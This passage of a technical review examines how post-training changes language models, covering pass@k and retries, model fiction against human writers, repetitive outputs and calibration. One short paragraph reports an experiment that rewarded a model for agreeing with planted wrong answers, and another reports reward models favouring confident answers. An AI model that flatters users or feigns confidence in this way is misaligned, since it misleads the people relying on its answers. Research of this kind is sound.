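To summarise a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues start from the area between pass@k and its final value at K attempts:

A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

This equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, counting zero for tasks the model never solves within K attempts. Dividing it by (K − 1) · (1 − pass@1) gives a score S(K) between 0 and 1, which is higher when retries solve more of the tasks that failed at first. The *sharpening tax* is the base model's score minus the finished model's.

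In the ten-problem example with K = 100, A is 18.3 for the base model and 0.07 for the trained one, and the tax is 0.19. If training had instead raised the success rate on all ten problems to 90%, the trained model would do better than the base model for every practical number of attempts. The tax would still be 0.18, because a model that usually succeeds on the first attempt gains little from retries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax reflects both lost solutions and faster success.

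This matters for their headline result, a positive tax at 128 attempts in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. In those 36, the finished model gained less from retries than the base model did, but the base model did not necessarily overtake it. Crossovers, where the base model does overtake, are better evidence of lost solutions, and they appear in most of the curves plotted for four of the models. The tax is still a useful warning sign, since an estimate from 8 attempts predicted its size at 32 attempts on other tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

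The comparison also can't show which stage of training caused the loss, because the finished models had been through mixtures of SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that their developers haven't fully disclosed. In the main comparison, the researchers switched off the finished models' reasoning mode, which may have reduced the number of problems they solved. Only the base models used the harness, which seems fair because the harness lowered the finished models' scores.

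### A sampler that lowers the tax

Oh and colleagues also ran their own reinforcement learning, with a method called posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS). It keeps a running estimate of how often the model solves each training task. The next attempts then use the temperature

T = τʰ

where h is 1 for a task the model never solves, 0 at a chosen target rate and −1 for one it always solves. With τ between 1.2 and 1.5, hard tasks get a temperature somewhat above 1 and easy tasks one somewhat below.

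The purpose is to produce more groups that contain both successes and failures, because GRPO can only learn from such groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. If a higher temperature raised the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 5%, that probability would rise from 8% to 34%. A higher temperature doesn't always help, but training with PTGS left fewer tasks without any success.

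The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two grid puzzles. In Sokoban the model pushes boxes to their targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses ice without falling into a hole. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
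| PPO with PTGS | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

PTGS improved both measures in all four comparisons and lowered the tax each time, though only from 0.029 to 0.028 for GRPO on FrozenLake. It recovered up to four fifths of the lost solutions, but every trained model still solved fewer puzzles in 128 attempts than the model had before this training. The test covered only two small puzzles and one model, but the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that better use of hard problems avoids much of the loss.

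### Does training ever add solutions?

Several studies dispute the sharpening view. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Oh and colleagues cite it as a leading example of that position. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of the gains could be luck, since a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

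Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that SFT is responsible for the sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they applied SFT first, it produced the gain in pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while raising pass@1.

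This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve pass@1 and pass@32 together. It is weaker evidence that SFT causes the sharpening, because Yue and colleagues found crossovers in models that had skipped SFT. Some of those crossovers appeared only at hundreds of attempts, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Their earliest checkpoints also started with a low pass@32, which could not fall much further, and they left out some early runs that failed to improve.

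Their other results fit the view that pretraining sets the limits. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to pretraining increased its gains considerably, but quadrupling the model's size did not. SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem also beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. As with distillation, examples could supply solutions the model rarely found in its own attempts.

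A trained model can also appear to have learned something new because the test of the base model was too strict. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had been judged on one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

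| Attempts allowed | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved problems that the base model could solve | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems some of the time, with an average success rate of 23.5%. None of the 29 is therefore evidence of a new ability, but the problems were easy and the definition of "new" was generous, so the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

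Some of the apparent gain in mathematics came from better formatting. Du and colleagues found that short training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another model of the same size, mostly taught it to put its answer in the required format. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored format. Over 2,000 more training steps, however, accuracy by this lenient standard rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. That fits the claim that longer training adds something, though a gain in single-attempt accuracy could still be sharpening.

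### A few borrowed decisions

Reinforcement learning may do more than favour outputs that were already likely under the base model, even if it adds no new solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, whereas power sampling, which favours whole answers that are likely under the base model, produced no consistent gain.

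The researchers then built a hybrid that runs both models at every step. If both models have the same most likely next token, the hybrid samples from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most likely token. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the trained model this way, and it scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. The researchers call these tokens "a few decisions", but an average answer of 6,200 tokens contains about 250 of them, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

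The first word had a considerable effect on accuracy. Every hybrid answer opened with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Also using the base model's own top-ranked token at the later points of disagreement raised this to 14.7%, so the rest of the hybrid's gain came from the trained model's particular choices. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but imitating this with a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%.

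So training with the reward had taught the model which choices to make, and the base model's own probabilities predicted those choices poorly. Power sampling did better on easier problems. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain in three pairs of models, measured from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B imply that it recovered 61%, measured from their low-temperature baseline. How far likelihood can replace a reward evidently depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. On the AIME, power sampling also nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer, from 12% to 22%.

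The hybrid also kept more of the base model's solutions. The table gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved in a separate, larger set of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

At 256 attempts, the base model had just caught up with the trained model, and the hybrid was 6 points ahead of both. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that the trained model found reasoning unavailable to the base model. But the hybrid's results show that most of the gain in accuracy is possible without the loss of variety that came with it.

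### Lucky guesses and usable answers

All these crossovers depend on counting a problem as solved if one attempt in hundreds succeeds. That standard can be too easy for competition mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Base models may benefit more from lucky guesses because their final answers vary more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave 9.4 different answers on average in 16 attempts, and the trained model gave 8.0.

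Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On the AIME the figure was 5 of 6, after they excluded one unclear case. The crossovers also appeared on programming tasks, where programs must pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing. The agent benchmarks check intermediate steps as well as the outcome. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on the AIME at very large k, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

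The larger objection is that a correct solution among 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Without a checker, people commonly take the most frequent answer. Over 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model in the hybrid study found the right answer at least once for 30% of the problems, but its most frequent answer was right for only 17%. For the trained model, the figures were 40% and 26%. The WebShop benchmark specifies which product fits the request, but a real shopping assistant can't buy 128 products to find the right one.

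For most users, then, pass@1 is the better measure, and training clearly improves it. Pass@k matters more to a programmer with a good set of tests or a mathematician with software that checks proofs.

### Long solutions and open theorems

When a base model seems unable to solve a problem, it can almost always produce a solution, but too rarely for anyone to find it. Making existing skills more reliable can therefore let the model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument for long chains of reasoning, where the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raised the reliability of each step to 99%, it would succeed 13% of the time. The training would only have made correct steps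 more frequent, but the model could now complete a proof that nobody could have found by sampling from the base model.

This could matter most for the strongest models, which the pass@k studies don't cover. Those studies used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and some of the training runs were short. Lambert argues that later training mostly draws out what a base model already has but, as Oh and colleagues note, thinks this view may fit light training recipes better than the most compute-heavy ones. Oh and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite for model size, since the crossover came earlier in larger models. But they didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether much heavier training goes beyond drawing out existing abilities.

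Proofs of long-open theorems are the clearest cases of models exceeding their training text, because no text contained the answer. Oh and colleagues cite OpenAI's report *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes* (September 2026), which concerns the Millennium Prize Problem of whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. They argue that such problems may be solved by an unusual attempt that works once, rather than by a routine that works every time.

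On that account, much of the success comes from search and checking. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of finding a proof, a million attempts have a 63% chance of including one, and a reliable checker can pick it out from the failures. The proof is equally valid whether the model needed one attempt or a million, so we can't tell from the result alone how much of the achievement came from training and how much from search and checking.

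## Finished models compared with human writers

Automatic checks can't reliably grade a summary or a short story, so researchers have readers compare a model's text with a person's. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers used SFT to train models to imitate posters' summaries of their own posts, then applied RLHF using labellers' judgments. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

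The models were compared with the same kind of text that SFT had taught them to imitate, so RLHF did lift their outputs above the median of that text. The 43% is about what an imperfect imitator should get. The standard wasn't high, though, because Reddit users often write these summaries quickly at the end of a long post. The RLHF summaries were also longer, which labellers liked, but a larger RLHF model still won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

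### The same excerpts, two kinds of reader

Skilled writers set a harder standard. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Each brief described the author's style, specified what should happen in the passage and included 20 samples of the author's work. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same briefs.

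This produced 150 pairs of human and model excerpts. Three of the MFA writers compared the quality of the two excerpts in each pair, never judging their own work. Nineteen general readers, from a pool of 516 people with college degrees, did the same. No reader knew which excerpt came from a model.

The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality. The general readers leaned towards the models, with an odds ratio of 1.82. These ratios sound more extreme than the underlying results, because they divide the odds that a reader picks the model's excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If the model's win rate is p, the odds ratio is

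[ p/(1 − p) ] / [ (1 − p)/p ] = [ p/(1 − p) ]²

An odds ratio of 0.13 means a win rate of about 27%, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean 12%. An odds ratio of 1.82 means a win rate of about 57%. A win rate is an average percentile, so the same excerpts averaged about the 27th percentile of these writers' work when judged by one group of readers and about the 57th when judged by the other.

The general readers barely agreed with each other about quality. They scored 0.08 and the trained readers 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57% is therefore an average over very different tastes, and does not reliably predict how any one general reader would rank a given excerpt. The trained readers were more consistent, but they had learned to write in the same kind of programme as the people they were judging, which may have favoured the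 human writers. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written text.

### Training on an author's books

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write the passage from its description. They left the passages that the briefs were based on out of the training data. The table gives the odds ratios before and after this training, with the corresponding win rates against the MFA writers.

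| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, trained readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Better written, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style, trained readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

By the trained readers' standard, the average quality percentile more than doubled after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which used no preference judgments or reward. A model that imitates its data writes better when the data is better, and here the data was the work of prize-winning novelists. The median cost of training and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

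Part of the gain probably came from removing the habits of an AI assistant. A program that detects AI-written text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the higher the probability the program gave that an excerpt was AI-written, the less often trained readers chose it. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of that relationship before fine-tuning and almost none after. General readers didn't mark excerpts down for sounding like AI. If the raters behind GPT-4o's preference training shared general readers' tastes, that training could have made its writing better by their standard and worse by that of MFA graduates.

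The fine-tuned result comes from only 30 model excerpts, each compared with three human ones. For the trained readers, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate on quality is about 52% to 63%. The human writers were also imitating another author in a short passage, and their briefs contained far less of that author's work than the model had trained on. The experiment did not test how the human writers would compare with the model when writing in their own voices or at novel length.

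### Film plots, Reddit stories and invented words

Models have done much worse against professional work when judged on originality. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 18 annotators 100 pairs of plots and asked which in each pair was more creative. The annotators chose the human plot in 88 pairs, a 12% win rate for the models. The plots came from a dataset built for *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose human plots come from films. Studios turn down most of the scripts they see, so the human plots were already highly selected. The instructions also asked about predictability and originality, but a reader can enjoy a predictable plot.

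Expert readers in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) had described similar weaknesses. They recognised AI stories by their poor endings and by characters who stated their feelings outright.

Newer models do better against amateurs. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that Reddit users had written from prompts with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing its source. The models averaged slightly higher than people on every quality except surprise, with 3.27 against 3.16 for creativity. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and neither would clearly remain so after correcting for the 11 comparisons.

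Models have also scored slightly higher than students on a test of inventing words and metaphors. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, gave the test to 24 students and 24 models. One task was to rename a familiar idea, and one answer called angry small dogs "fur missiles". On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, with the best student at 0.56. However, the students were all non-native speakers of English, and a GPT-4-based tool did the scoring.

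### Why beating the average isn't beating the best

The human average includes a lot of weak writing. A model whose stories are slightly better than that average will win most comparisons with randomly chosen people but lose most comparisons with a writer who is consistently well above average.

Selecting the best stories can widen the gap. Suppose the quality of human stories follows a bell curve, and a model's stories average 0.3 standard deviations higher but vary half as much. The model wins 61% of comparisons with randomly chosen human stories. An editor then picks the best story from a pool of human stories and the best from a pool of model stories. The table shows the average quality of each pick, in standard deviations above the human average.

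| Stories in each pool | Best human story | Best model story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.92 |

When each pool has three or more stories, the best human story is better on average than the best model story. About one model story in 40,000 would reach the top 1% of human stories. Editors have worked on most of the fiction people read, so a model can write better stories than the typical person who writes them and still disappoint readers.

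The reversal happens only if the model's stories vary less in quality than people's. If the two varied equally, the model would keep its lead in pools of any size. Tutone and colleagues' ratings varied about as much for models as for people, but those ratings combined five models, and disagreement among raters could hide a difference. A single model that keeps writing the same few stories probably varies less.

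### Judges that prefer model writing

Tutone and colleagues also had a large open-source language model rate the same 200 stories. It rated the model-written stories significantly higher than the Reddit stories on all 11 qualities, and gave every model-written story full marks on six, including originality and creativity. The gap in its ratings for novelty was 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 among human readers. Its gap for creativity was no larger than the readers', but only because it also gave the Reddit stories an average of 4.90 out of 5.

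A judge that gives every model story full marks can't pick the best of them, and using its scores as a reward would not favour any of those stories over the others. It also ranked the human stories poorly. Its ratings correlated with readers' ratings at 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 correlations, and 0.01 for surprise.

This bias matters more because reward models, which developers use in training, can share it. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick the story that people preferred from each of 1,133 groups of four. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best of the existing judges, with 66.3%. Eight specialised reward models scored between 15% and 50%, and four of them did worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tended to favour stories by models over stories by people, so training a model on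 their scores could push it away from the best human writing.

They then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many of them built from human fiction, and it scored 75.0% on the test. The test is somewhat biased towards language models' preferences, because four models chose most of the preferred stories before people checked them.

The bias isn't universal. When Lu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a detailed marking scheme, it gave the human film plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the models' plots 2.02. But it was too harsh to be much use, giving only three of the 150 human plots, and none of the models' plots, at least 4 for both logic and originality. A win rate from a model judge, such as the 97% for Olmo 3's stories against its base model, therefore needs to be checked against human readers' judgments before it is treated as a percentile of quality.

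### Ten good stories with three plots

Even a perfect judge of single stories could miss flaws in a collection. Suppose an editor asks a model for ten stories, and each is at the 70th percentile of what human contributors send in. All ten are above the contributors' median, and the model's win rate against the contributors is 70%. But if eight of the ten share a plot, the editor has only three plots to choose from.

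Ten human submissions picked at random would include about five below the median. If all their plots differ, the other five still give the editor more good plots than the model did. There is also a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is in the top tenth of submissions, whereas none of the model's stories ranks that high.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* that participants who received ideas from a model wrote stories that readers found more creative, but the stories were more alike.

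### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such repetition, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, then tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 responses from each model to each query. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

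Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. An editor who spread the request for ten stories across several models might therefore get less variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated queries, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same query share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between pairs of same-query answers that expressed different ideas, such as time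 as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-query pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but a substantial effect remains.

They also re-examined the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. The original study described two main clusters, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 of its own responses, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The correction makes the models look more repetitive on this prompt, but time was an unusually uniform topic. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of classifiable responses.

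Neither study measured how often people would compare time to a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a faithful imitator of human writing would use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Lu and colleagues compared plots written by models with plots written by humans, looking for common sequences of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb. They found at least one in 97% of the models' plots and 77% of the human ones. In one frequent pattern, the hero's life "takes a turn when" something happens. A reader who saw that sentence only once would have no reason to object to it.

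### Less surprising sentences

Professional writers also make less predictable choices within a story. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, studied stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. A model was given a story up to some point and wrote the next sentence. Sui then compared the model's sentence with the writer's by average surprisal per token, which is the negative log-probability under that same model. Across 28 models, the writer's sentence typically had two to four times the surprisal of the model's.

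Part of this gap would appear even if authors and models were equally unpredictable. On average,

surprisal of the author's text = H(author) + D(author ‖ model)

surprisal of the model's text = H(model)

where H is entropy and D is the KL divergence. A model that misjudges what an author will write next therefore finds the author surprising for that reason alone.

Sui therefore relies more on a second measure, which is the probability of a sentence given the preceding text minus its probability without that text. By this measure too, human writers' sentences depended less on what came before than the models' did. The difference was about a quarter larger for creative writing than for essays or news.

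The base models' results seem to conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues, who found that a small base model's text at T = 1 was less probable than human text. But Sui's models added one sentence at a time to a professional's story, so an odd token couldn't derail a whole text, and Sui reports medians, which rare failures hardly affect.

Later training usually widened the gap in surprisal. For Gemma-3-4B on *New Yorker* stories, the human writer's sentence was 2.2 times as surprising as the base model's and 3.9 times as surprising as the instruction-tuned model's. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the ratio hardly changed. The evidence is weaker on Sui's preferred measure. By that measure, the gap on *New Yorker* stories widened in seven of 11 pairs of models, often only slightly.

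It's also unclear how much surprise contributes to quality. Sui found that more surprising continuations tended to score higher for writing quality, but the correlations averaged only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for models' text. The scores came from a reward model that picked the preferred story 24% of the time in a test by Xia and colleagues, slightly worse than guessing.

### Elara and Elias

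Characters' names are much easier to count than plots or ideas. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When free to choose names, a typical model used its most common one for more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Leo is also the most common name in the French birth records the researchers used, but it accounts for only 0.7% of those births, compared with 16.6% of the characters in the models' French stories.

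Two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as they would if the model used about 14 names equally often. If a model's most common name goes to 22% of its characters, a reader of ten of its stories, each with one named character, has a 68% chance of seeing that name at least twice. Birth records are an imperfect standard for fiction because novelists also have favourite names, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one for Leo.

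Some of this repetition comes from post-training examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

When the researchers told each model to avoid its 20 most common names, the models mostly adopted new favourites. One Gemma model, for example, switched to Hemlock. The share of names in English stories that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%, as models started inventing names. A general request to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect.

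A different method reduced the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4%. The model writes a story with blanks in place of names and then proposes five sets of names. Software picks a set, avoiding names the model has used often.

Three people then compared stories in pairs without knowing how the names had been chosen. In 12 pairs that set this method against the models' usual naming, a majority of readers found the new names more natural in six, the usual names more natural in two, and neither in four. On creativity, they preferred the story with the usual names in seven of the ten pairs they decided. The test was small, and neither result is statistically significant. A reader also has little reason to mind the name Elara in a single story. The software could avoid the repetition because it kept a count across stories. An ordinary reward model doesn't, because it scores one output at a time.

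## What happens to calibration

Repetition also affects how far people can trust a model's answers. If a model names the same composer in 14 of 20 attempts at a trivia question, a user might infer a 70% chance that the composer is right. This inference works surprisingly well for base models, but a fine-tuned model may name the same composer all 20 times, whether or not the answer is right.

### Why imitation produces calibration

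Suppose a base model is consistently overconfident, so that when it gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to explain why pretraining tends to remove such errors. A simple rule would improve the model's predictions in these cases by lowering the probability of every phrasing of the most likely answer until the total is 60%.

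If the favourite has probability q and is right with frequency p, the average loss from predicting whether it is right is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q = p. Moving q from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it by about 0.023 nats per question, a small but easy gain. The rule multiplies the favourite's odds by 0.64, so it has the same form as the tilt a reward produces, but here the size of the tilt depends on how often the answer is right.

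Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn. To apply a correction, the model has to adjust its first word, so it must predict from the question alone how likely it is to reach each answer. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation.

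The argument also applies only to questions whose right answers match the text the model learned from. A model that imitates a common misconception is calibrated about what people write but not about what is true.

### How a reward breaks the link

Preference fine-tuning doesn't minimise prediction loss, so it doesn't tend to correct overconfidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the base model gives the right one 70% of the time. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148. Under the tilted distribution, the model gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. If it had started at 30%, it would reach 98.5%. The near-certainty is justified in both cases because the reward favoured the right answer.

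Suppose there are 100 such questions and the base model is calibrated. On each question it gives its more common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right on 70 of them. A single draw is therefore right 58% of the time, since 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58. Now suppose a learned reward favours the right answer on 85 questions and the wrong one on 15. The fine-tuned model gives the rewarded answer about 99% of the time on every question, so it is right about 85% of the time. Its accuracy has risen by 27 percentage points, but a user who estimates accuracy from how often the model repeats an answer would put it at 99%. As β shrinks, the gap between confidence and accuracy approaches the reward's error rate.

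Preference fine-tuning can worsen calibration while improving accuracy, even when the reward adds no knowledge. If the reward always favoured the answer the base model already preferred, accuracy would rise from 58% to 70% because the model would stop giving its second choice. But its sampled confidence would rise to nearly 100%, well above its accuracy.

Real reward models may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

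Automatic checks avoid mistaken rewards during training, but the model also has to answer new questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model trained to near-certainty on one question will be nearly as certain on similar ones, where it may be wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before the GRPO training, in a model that had already been post-trained.

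A flawed reward doesn't always worsen calibration on other questions. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't find the collapse named in the title, but the training was short and the model often didn't agree with the planted answers.

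### Measuring confidence by sampling

The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

error = Σ (share of answers in the band) · | accuracy − average confidence |

Zero is perfect. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 60% of the time would score 0.4.

A model's confidence is hard to measure on open-ended questions because it can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Software extracted the final result for most maths answers, and for the rest, a second language model reduced each answer to a short standard form. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's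 answer was right.

More than 650 experiments covered models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Larger and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. The base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This fits the theory, because SFT minimises prediction loss and DPO doesn't.

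Written-out reasoning disrupted calibration on maths even in base models, but it made them underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of its samples. This does little harm to someone who takes a majority vote. Since base models can also be poorly calibrated when they reason, poor calibration in a reasoning model isn't necessarily a result of its fine-tuning.

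### Six base models and their finished versions

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, but few developers have published such measurements since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

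Outside researchers can still test open models. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured a model's confidence in each answer by the probability it gave that answer's letter. They also tested whether the chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, made a difference. The table gives averages over the six models.

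| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

In the paper, the first step raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Calibration error roughly tripled, and with the chat format it was 3.6 times that of the base models.

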